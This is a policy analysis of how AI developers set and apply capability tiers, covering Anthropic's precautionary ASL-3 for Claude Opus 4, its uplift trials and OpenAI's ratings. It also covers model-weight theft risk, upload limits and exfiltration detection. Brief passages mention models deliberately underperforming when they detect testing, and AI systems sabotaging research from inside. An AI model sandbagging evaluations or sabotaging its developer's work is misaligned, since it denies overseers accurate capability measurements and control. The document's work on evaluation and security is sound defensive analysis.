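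Small trials also leave a lot of doubt. Suppose ten novices try to plan an attack with Model M's help and none produces a workable plan. If each novice had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10). The trial therefore can't confidently exclude a success rate of one in four. To exclude a rate of 1% with the same confidence, about 300 novices would all have to fail. A model may also deliberately underperform if it can tell it is being tested.

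### The evidence developers accept

Since no single test can prove absence, developers combine test scores, trials with people and comparisons with earlier models.

A developer can set two score thresholds in advance, treating the ability as ruled out below the lower one and present above the upper one. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic set these thresholds at 50% and 80%, and a score in between called for more evidence. A developer can also test for an easier ability that the dangerous one depends on. To rule out automated AI research, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This method works only while models still fail the easier tasks.

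A low score is weak evidence of low capability unless the testers tried hard to raise it. Under version 2.2, they had to test models without refusal training and allow for the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to explain the test results and check that failures came from the model and not from the design of the test.

Trials with people come closer to the real concern. In red teaming, experts question the model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model and another without it, and the difference in their results is the "uplift". Uplift trials were rare in 2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

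Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes little effort, but it can exclude the higher tier for the new model only if the earlier one was safely below the threshold and the new one is no better. If the new model is clearly better, the developer has to know how far below the threshold the earlier one was. Developers seldom know this, as the attempts to measure safety margins showed.

### Claude Opus 4

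Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the biological weapons threshold to qualify for ASL-2, but the model had improved on some of the tests that stand in for weapons work. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to build stronger protections early and apply them to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic was therefore already leaning toward the higher tier before it had Opus 4's final results.

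A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and use them. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 from different points in training, including versions without safety training. Some versions were stronger in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so the company gave its decision-makers the highest scores achieved by any version. One internal team wrote the assessment, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the tier.

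The table gives the main biological results for Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4. For each virology score, the models had five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning to acquire a bioweapon | Acceptable up to 2.8x; significant extra risk from 5x | 1.53x | 1.70x | 2.53x |
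| Long virology task 1 | Out below 0.50; in above 0.80 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Out below 0.50; in above 0.80 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing virus DNA that evades screening | Full design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

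In the uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

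Opus 4's uplift of 2.53x was below the 2.8x that Anthropic had considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small. If the group without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.86x. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5x in this trial, because even a perfect score with Claude would have been an uplift of 4x over the 25% scored without it. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the gap between the two groups' scores.

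The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper mark on one virology task and between the marks on the other. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the bioweapons questions, although Anthropic thought the human grading made that test unreliable. Deloitte's experts, who questioned the model over three days, found substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers thought Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

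Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, and applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold.

#### How far the tests supported the decision

Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, although the evidence was mixed. It scored above the threshold for ruling out the ability on both virology tasks, and its uplift result came from an earlier version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. But Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the outcome. The company made an overall judgement for both models, and an outsider could not have predicted either decision from the published thresholds alone.

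None of these tests measured the danger directly. Version 2.2 defined the threshold by what people could achieve with funding and up to a year of work, compared with what online resources offered in 2023. Anthropic's participants had two days to produce a written plan. The company called such trials much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, and said it was unsure how uplift in a trial would translate into uplift in the world or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, after the release of Opus 4.

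During one virology task, Sonnet 4 refused part of the work, and the testers had to use a version without safety training to finish it. On the other task, the finished models scored higher than the versions without safety training. Removing refusals therefore does not always bring out a model's best performance, so testers have to try both versions.

Anthropic did rule out the tier above, ASL-4. The tests for it concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and creative biology questions, and could not complete them consistently even with specialist tools. The company admitted that its work on ASL-4 threats was preliminary and that one of the tests was hard to relate to a real threat. These tests were weaker than the ones for ASL-3, but ASL-4 was easier to rule out because the model was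 further from the threshold.

### The attackers ASL-3 had to stop

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version no longer covered "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It still covered what Anthropic called basic insiders, who have no access to those systems.

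Anthropic argued that the danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. For automated research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require theft.

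One thief can do more harm than the argument about weapons implies. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving the public a model without safeguards. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it finds one, but it could not repair a published model. The exclusion may also weaken protection against outsiders, including the organised cybercriminals that the standard still required Anthropic to stop. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and controls that cannot stop a particular employee may not stop a criminal who has that employee's password and computer.

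The timing of the change also made it look as if Anthropic had lowered the requirement to fit what it had built. If Anthropic had concluded before May 14 that it could not rule out ASL-3, the broader standard would have applied until that date. The policy did allow temporary measures if they gave the same level of assurance.

#### The dispute over cloud companies

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, November 2025) argued that the company was breaching even the narrower standard, which covered corporate espionage teams. Habryka inferred from Claude's wide availability on cloud services that its weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could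 then extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He criticized Anthropic for not keeping a commitment it had made, but he did not call its choice reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, with no exceptions. He later pointed to the May 14 change. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the change put this kind of attack outside the standard because the people involved would count as sophisticated insiders. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups.

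Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partner companies had it. But the policy's wording, access to "systems that process model weights", is broader, and Karnofsky said he did not know why. Habryka argued that on Karnofsky's narrower reading, a cloud executive without authorised access was not an excluded insider, so Anthropic still had to stop that executive's espionage team.

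Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers and defines its two kinds of insider in a footnote to that phrase, so it is hard to read either kind as including executives of other companies. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that could settle whether Anthropic's protections would fail. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships, and Habryka had no inside knowledge of the data centres. Anthropic said in its report on activating ASL-3 that partners hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

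### What a precautionary label is worth

Because of Opus 4's label, Anthropic had to protect the model against criminal groups and terrorists even after the May change, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

But the label only identifies a standard, and the company that applies it can also rewrite it. "ASL-3" referred to a different list of attackers on May 13 than on May 15. To judge how well a model is protected, an outsider needs to know which version of the standard applies and what its terms mean, and needs some evidence that the developer meets it. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Habryka would have learned more from a published audit of the finished controls that covered the cloud companies than from an argument about the word "insider".

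It also matters whether a developer says that a model has reached a threshold or only that it is treating the model as if it had. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether this distinction meant that the company had technically kept its promises. The distinction should make no difference to security, because version 2.2 required the same protections in both cases. But the provisional wording makes it easier for the developer to remove the protections later. It also weakens the developer's argument for asking governments and other companies to respond, as Anthropic found when it was uncertain itself.

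### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI made two similar decisions. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence but could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

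In all three cases, the developer treated doubt as a reason for more protection. Anthropic's policy required this, while OpenAI went further than its ordinary rule required. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but outsiders have less reason to expect it to make the same choice next time, especially if the safeguards would delay an important release.

Such doubts should be easier to settle in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, but they can't let novices make a real pathogen. Still, a practice network may be less well defended than a real target, or lack the staff who would notice an intrusion. If the model breaks in, the developer may still be unsure whether it has crossed a threshold that concerns real attacks.

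A precautionary rating issued at release protects the weights during testing only if the developer has already put the stricter security in place. OpenAI, for example, added its new controls a month before it released ChatGPT agent.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that since Opus 4 its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds, but that it often could not tell whether they had crossed them. It called this the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they were not a strong argument that it was high either.

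Tests lose their value in this way when models that are still below the threshold start to pass them. The developer earlier estimated a 35% chance that Model M needs more than the lower tier. Suppose 95% of models above the threshold pass a test, but only 10% of those below it do. If Model M passes, the chance rises to 84%. Suppose that after two years of general progress, 90% of models below the threshold also pass. A pass then raises the chance only from 35% to 36%.

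The virology questions with images had already reached this point in 2025. Sonnet 3.7 scored above the expert average and was still judged below the threshold, so Opus 4's slightly higher score was little evidence of which side of the threshold it was on. A developer can write harder tests, but it also has to establish how each one relates to real attacks. Anthropic noted that deciding a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold.

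Anthropic partly foresaw this problem. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it warned that for a substantial period it might be unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. At the time, it chose to apply the stricter safeguards in such cases. That approach protects the weights when the company can meet the stricter tier's requirements. At the next tier, it could force a company to build extremely expensive security or stop training because of a doubt that no available test can remove.

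#### How version 3.0 responded

Version 3.0 of the policy kept the ASL-3 protections but relied less on the tests. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says this model was the first Anthropic assessed under the new policy. According to the summary, the company now puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. It assesses that risk in regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic says will explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the company's safeguards relate to one another.

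This describes an uncertain result more honestly. A developer can report that a model gives substantial help with some steps of making a weapon and little with others, without pretending that the total is clearly above or below a threshold. But the developer still has to use that description to decide which protections to store the weights under. Without thresholds set in advance, outsiders have less to check that decision against.

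Outside reviewers could partly make up for this. But GovAI points out that the policy requires them only when a model is "highly capable" by a very demanding definition and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Otherwise the company judges its own work. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require outside review, though it was running trials of the process. The same version of the policy ended the company's pledge to pause development, so an unresolved doubt is now less likely to stop it.

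In biology, the question is now whether models have reached ASL-4. The contents list of a later Anthropic system card includes an ASL-4 uplift trial in virology, expert red teaming, and further red teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A laboratory that already applies ASL-3 to its best models no longer needs to know exactly when they crossed that threshold, but it does need to know whether they are still below the next one, where the protections are harder to build.

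### Lowering a tier

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered a model's tier after raising it as a precaution. Anthropic left open the possibility of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

The evidence for such a step is hard to get. A model's known abilities tend to grow as testers find better ways to use it, so repeating the same tests is unlikely to make it look safer. The developer would need evidence that the scores indicate less risk than it feared, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. The trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results.

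A developer also gains less from lowering a tier than it spent on raising it. By the time a long trial ends, the developer usually has a stronger model that needs the same protections. If both models are in the same facility, moving the older one to weaker security saves little. The developer is more likely to drop the deployment safeguards, because their costs continue for as long as people use the model, and it could do so while keeping the weights under their current security.

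Anthropic has more often changed its requirements than reclassified a model. In October 2024, it stopped using an early threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, as a trigger for ASL-3, saying it no longer thought the abilities it had originally specified called for that standard. The May 2025 change reduced what ASL-3 security had to achieve. In February 2026, according to GovAI, the company dropped the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, which had required ASL-3 security, and kept only a higher research threshold.

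Each change may have been justified, because early thresholds were guesses and a company should correct them. But a developer can lower a requirement this way without showing that any model is less dangerous than previously thought. Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

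A developer can make a provisional tier easier to review by stating at the start what would end it. For Model M, the developer might promise to return to the lower tier if a laboratory trial of a stated size finds no more than a stated uplift, and to report progress every six months. Before moving the weights, it should retest Model M with the latest tools and training methods. If it lowers the tier in week 80, a thief who takes the weights in week 81 can use everything researchers have discovered since the original tests in week 32.

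## The risk of theft while security is being raised

Once Model M's developer decides in week 32 that the model needs the higher tier, it can halt all training and call off the release the same day. Halting training keeps the model from becoming more capable, and delaying the release keeps it away from customers who might misuse it. But a thief who has broken into the network can copy the weights as easily as before, because they remain on the training cluster, in researchers' experiments and on the servers that run the model inside the company. To end the exposure window, the developer has to finish the upgrade or securely delete every copy, and few developers would delete a model they had spent months training.

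### Three delays

Model M's exposure window lasts from week 24 to week 44 and consists of three delays.

| Delay | Model M | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| From gaining the ability to a full test | 4 weeks (24 to 28) | More frequent tests |
| From the test to a decision | 4 weeks (28 to 32) | Agreeing in advance on thresholds and on who decides |
| From the decision to a finished upgrade | 12 weeks (32 to 44) | Starting to build before the decision |

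Faster testing and decisions can remove at most eight of the 20 weeks. Halting work on the model shortens the upgrade only if the developer can move engineers from that work to improving security.

A safety margin helps by giving a warning before the model becomes dangerous. If a test triggers w weeks before the model crosses the threshold, the exposure window is

d + u − w,

where d is the time the developer takes to decide and u is the time it takes to upgrade. If the result is negative, there is no exposure. For Model M, d + u is 16 weeks. In the earlier example where the true margin was only 3x, the test came in week 22, two weeks before the model crossed the threshold, so the window would still be 14 weeks. To avoid any exposure, a test would have to trigger by week 8, but Model M has no weights until week 10. The warning would have to come from tests of its predecessor.

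### How the risk adds up

Suppose thieves succeed at a constant rate of r per year. The chance of a theft during t years of exposure is then

P = 1 − e^(−rt).

The table uses an invented theft rate of 0.05 per year, which gives a chance of just under 5% in any one year. It also shows the effect of doubling that rate.

| Exposure window | Rate of 0.05 a year | Rate of 0.10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4% | 0.8% |
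| 20 weeks (Model M) | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Six months | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 18 months | 7.2% | 13.9% |

A real rate would not be constant. An attacker who starts from nothing may need months to break in, so a 30-day window could be safer than the table suggests. But the attacker may already be inside when the model becomes dangerous. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups, such as those working for states, go undiscovered for years. Thirty days may be enough for a group that is already inside to steal the model.

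### Whether a late pause attracts thieves

Vaniver pointed out, in an aside, that pausing work to improve security could itself lead to a theft. The laboratory might leak that it has a dangerous model, and anyone who heard this would know that the model was worth stealing and not yet fully protected. Attackers who had been ignoring the laboratory would then have a reason to strike before it finished the upgrade.

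If the pause doubles the rate of theft for 18 months, the chance that the weights are stolen rises from 7.2% to 13.9%. For Model M, the rate would double only during the twelve-week upgrade, so the chance would rise from 1.9% to 3.0%. Such a pause would reduce the overall risk of theft only if it more than halved the time the upgrade takes. If the freed engineers finished in five weeks instead of twelve, the chance would fall to 1.7%, even though everyone knew about the pause.

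The effect of the news depends on who hears it. Intelligence services presumably already watch the leading AI developers and know that the newest model is likely to be the most valuable. The news might still lead them to act sooner, because a state that has already built its hacking tools can use them on another target at little extra cost, as RAND explains. Criminals and extremists probably learn more from the news, since they have many targets to choose from. A disgruntled employee might also learn that a file they can access is worth far more than they had thought.

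The closest real case is Astra, because OpenAI announced its suspicions about the model while still strengthening its safeguards. No report of a theft appears to have followed, but even at the doubled rate in the table, the chance of a theft within twelve weeks would be only about 2%, and OpenAI might not have noticed one.

#### Keeping the pause secret

A developer could pause without telling anyone outside the company. If the pause stays secret, the chance that Model M is stolen stays at 1.9%. If news of the pause leaks halfway through the upgrade, the chance rises to 2.5%.

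It is hard to keep secret that a model is dangerous, because anyone who knows can reveal it in one sentence, whereas stealing the weights means copying terabytes of data. Employees will notice that a training run has stopped, a cloud provider may notice idle chips, and security contractors will receive urgent orders. The longest upgrades are the hardest to hide, and a doubled rate of theft does the most damage during them.

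Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping. A government can't protect a model it doesn't know about, and other developers with similar models don't learn that they may need to act too. Nobody outside the developer can check that it really paused. The developer could instead tell the government immediately and the public once the upgrade is finished. It could also schedule a pause after every training run, so that outsiders would learn nothing from the pause.

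#### Strengthening security early

Publicity is less risky for a developer that has already put the higher tier's protections in place. Anthropic had done this when it announced its precautionary use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, so would-be thieves who learned that the model might be valuable also learned that it had become harder to steal.

Starting security work early shortens the exposure window, whereas secrecy can only keep the rate of theft from rising. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer will have paid for unnecessary security, but the break-even calculation includes that cost.

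### How long upgrades take

Twelve weeks may be realistic for a developer that has already done much of the work. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about three months after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, although it had probably built some of the protections before then. Security against states takes much longer. RAND says that at SL4 developers can no longer rely on software for their most important protections and may have to change how they set up data centres. It advises developers that need to climb several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures for the higher levels while still finishing the lower ones.

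Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security staff from AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as building secure facilities and buying suitable hardware. Chip manufacturers, for example, need years to develop new security features, so AI developers have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed. The task force is unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

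Thiergart had described the same goal in her May 2025 talk *Security*. She hoped that American laboratories would have the option of SL5 within three years, and thought the effort was probably starting about three years late.

Even if the task force succeeds, a developer that waits for a test result before switching on SL5 could leave a dangerous model exposed for six months. At the rates in the table, the chance of theft during that time is 2.5%, or 4.9% if the news attracts thieves.

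In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that the US government build small, highly secure pilot sites. In an emergency, these sites could take in models found to be dangerous only after training. The developer would still have to move the weights but would not have to wait for a secure site to be built. The sites would have enough computers to run a model but not to pretrain one, which would suit a model whose training had been paused. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

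Models can pass from one threshold to the next faster than developers can build this kind of security. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced about seven months later that it believed Astra was Critical. The High rating was precautionary, so the time between models actually reaching the two thresholds may have been different. OpenAI sets no RAND level for Critical, so the rating does not imply that Astra needed SL5. But a developer that needed two years for its next security upgrade would have had to start in September 2024, 17 months before the High rating, to finish by the Astra announcement.

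### Limits on outbound data

A developer can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold them. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, estimated GPT-4's weights at 2 terabytes. Sending that much over the network would take a thief 83 days if the limit were 1 gigabyte an hour, but only 20 hours if it were 100 gigabytes an hour.

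In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that a developer might be able to limit uploads from its servers so tightly that an attacker with complete control of them still could not get the weights out, while the company continued to serve customers. He considered this limit relatively simple to enforce compared with keeping a skilled attacker out.

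The table shows how long a theft would take if the thief used the whole allowance. Model M has 200 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights occupy 0.4 terabytes.

| Weights | 1 GB a day | 1 GB an hour | 1 TB a day | 100 GB an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M (0.4 TB) | 400 days | 17 days | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 TB | 2,000 days | 83 days | 2 days | 20 hours |
| 2 TB, shrunk to a quarter | 500 days | 21 days | 12 hours | 5 hours |

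The last row is for a thief who stores each parameter less precisely, which shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

#### Released and unreleased models

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimated in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day, roughly the size of a leading model's weights. With a limit at that level, a thief could send out the weights in about a day. A commenter on the post about text compression objected that using the whole allowance would make every customer's request fail, which somebody would surely notice, so the thief would have to use the spare capacity that the developer leaves for busy periods. If the limit were 20% above normal traffic, sending a terabyte would take five days.

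Compressing text before sending it would let the developer lower the limit. Karvonen proposed another method, in which a language model checks outgoing text and flags anything that looks too improbable to be an ordinary answer. Weights disguised as text would probably look like gibberish. The developer could then apply a very low limit to any unchecked output.

An unreleased model has no customers, so its developer can set a much lower limit from the start. A limit below about 2.9 gigabytes a day would make stealing Model M take longer than its 20-week exposure window. That much data holds roughly 500 million words of English, far more than the company's researchers could read in a day.

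A limit on data transfers is harder to keep to when a training run is spread across several data centres, because they have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues, transfers above the limit would have to go on encrypted physical media, which might make training across sites impossible. A developer that has paused training does not need these transfers, so it can lower the limit immediately and make the weights safer before the full security upgrade is ready.

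#### How much protection the limits give

Experts consulted by RAND disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm it. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different uses of the computers in mind, since a low limit is much easier to accept for a stored model than for a busy public service.

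Anthropic described its limits on outbound traffic as preliminary in May 2025. It uses them to detect and block unusual traffic, and eventually wants them to be low enough that a thief who has broken through most of its other defences would still struggle to finish stealing a model before being caught. RAND's plan for SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit. If software enforces the limit, an intruder who takes over that software can raise it.

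Someone also has to monitor the traffic, because a thief taking 1 gigabyte an hour could copy 2 terabytes in 83 days, well within Model M's 140-day window. Network limits will not stop an employee who carries out a storage drive or copies the weights from a less protected computer.

### The record of thefts

The two early leaks that RAND counted involved models from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in January 2024. In both cases, whoever leaked the weights had apparently received them legitimately, so neither leak shows that outsiders could break into a leading laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment backed by about 30 governments, found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025.

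The closest case since then involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that a criminal group stole billing information and access credentials in a breach Fireworks discovered on October 6. On October 24, attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, added that attackers in the earlier breach had in some cases gained access to partly built AI models.

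Attackers have now reached unfinished models at a commercial AI company, though the reports do not establish that anyone copied those models or that they were dangerous. Fireworks helps customers use models whose weights are already public, so the unfinished ones were probably adaptations of these. The second breach came less than three weeks after Fireworks discovered the first. Nobody has shown that news of the first attracted the second, but a company that has just found a weakness can't count on having time to fix it before another attack.

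Copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, is better documented. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies said six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked a core group of them to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but said Moonshot had not broken into its systems.

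Distillation usually copies only some of a model's abilities, and stronger protection for the weights would not prevent it. Delaying the release of an untested model does prevent it, because outsiders can't query a model they have no access to, but the weights remain exposed to theft.

#### What the lack of confirmed thefts implies

Suppose that five leading developers each held valuable weights for three years, or 15 developer-years in total. If each developer suffered an average of 0.05 thefts a year, there would still be a 47% chance of no thefts at all. A record without thefts would therefore be strong evidence only against rates above 0.20 a year, the rate at which the chance of no thefts falls to 5%. If only half of all thefts became public, a record without public thefts would be strong evidence only against rates above 0.40 a year.

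Many thefts might never become public. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been revealed. Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore compatible with the 5% used in this section, but also with a rate several times higher or close to zero.

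### Why stolen weights may become more dangerous later

A copy of Model M stolen before week 24 could be useful to a thief if researchers later found a better post-training method. With the method from the earlier example, which is equivalent to doubling the compute, a copy from week 17 would be enough. The exposure window would then run from week 17 to the upgrade in week 44, which is 27 weeks instead of 20, and the chance of theft at a rate of 0.05 would rise from 1.9% to 2.6%. The thief would also need the skill and computers to finish training the copy.

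A larger improvement could make even the predecessor dangerous. Model M crosses the threshold at about 4.7 times its predecessor's effective compute, so a method equivalent to a fivefold increase in effective compute would take the predecessor past it too. Moving only Model M behind stronger protections would then leave an older, equally useful target in the lower tier. The developer can reduce this risk with little effort by deleting intermediate copies it no longer needs.

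A stolen model also loses some of its relative value over time. In its later study of research know-how, RAND found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continued, after 16 months a competitor would need only a quarter of the compute to train a model as good as Model M. A well-funded group would then gain less from stealing Model M. But a small group that could not afford even the cheaper training run would still gain a great deal, because it would only have to run the stolen copy. The developer therefore can't assume that an old copy is harmless just because newer models are better.

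### Approving security before training

A developer can avoid much of this exposure by requiring someone to approve the security plan before training begins. That person would review the forecast of the model's capabilities, check that suitable protections are in place, and compare how long the next security upgrade would take with how soon the model might need it. If the upgrade would take too long, they could block training.

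Raising security need not delay Model M's training. The upgrade takes twelve weeks and the model crosses the threshold in week 24, so the developer could start training in week 10 as planned if it began the upgrade by week 12. To also protect the copies that a better method could later make dangerous, it would have to begin by week 5. The developer does not know these dates in advance, so the approver should allow for the chance that the ability appears earlier than forecast.

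A refusal at this stage is also less likely to lead to a theft, because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet. If news of the refusal leaks, thieves learn what the company expects to build, but there are no weights to steal. And the company has not yet used months of computing time on a model it would be reluctant to set aside.

The main objection is that the approver has to rely on forecasts, which have a poor record on AI. Model M had only about a one-in-three chance of needing more than the lower tier, so a strict approver would often demand protection that proved unnecessary, while a lenient one might approve almost anything. An approver who works for the company faces the same commercial pressure as everyone else there. Both Nevo and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, name companies' incentives as an obstacle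 to better security. An outside approver would be more independent, but neither the EU's AI Act nor California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to wait for permission before training.

Approval before each run also comes too late for protections that take years to build. If the upgrade took six months, Model M's developer would have to start it two weeks before week 0 to be ready by week 24. It would have to decide on secure buildings and specialised chips while designing its data centres, perhaps several models earlier. Nevo therefore recommends that the US develop the means to reach SL5 now, even if developers do not use all of them immediately. This would not settle which models need SL5, but it would let developers protect those models once that is known.

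## What to do when a model turns out to need a higher tier

If nobody blocks the training run, Model M's developer learns in week 32 that it has kept a dangerous model under the lower tier for eight weeks. It has to decide quickly which work to stop, who may still use the weights and whether to keep them at all. Anthropic's 2023 policy, which the company has since replaced, set out a procedure that covers most of the options a developer has.

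### The steps in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Responding is easiest for a developer that has already built the next tier's protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to make sure the protections were active before it continued training, so they would cover every copy of the model saved from then on. Copies saved earlier would get the same protection only if someone found and moved them, which Anthropic's procedure did not mention.

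If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was. The pause keeps a model from crossing the threshold while staff investigate, but the existing weights stay under the lower tier's protections. A pause would do even less for Model M, because its training ended in week 28 and by week 32 the developer can pause only further post-training and experiments.

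The analysis had to establish whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic could resume training only after writing new tests and revising its policy with the board's approval. These requirements made it harder to dismiss an inconvenient result. But the people judging the test still worked for a company that wanted to resume training, and their new tests could be too lenient. A conclusion that the alarm was false would be more convincing if an outside reviewer confirmed it.

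If the model really was close to the threshold, training had to stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. This rule has the advantage of ending the pause when the protection exists, rather than on a preset date. But the pause could last for years, because Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 and the strongest security takes years to build. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying customers with models that had already passed their tests. It also reserved the option to loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

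#### Locking down the weights

Model M has already passed the threshold. Anthropic promised that in this case it would immediately lock down access to the weights and call in executives, including the chief executive and the head of security, to decide whether to delete the weights. It would then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy, for instance by testing more often.

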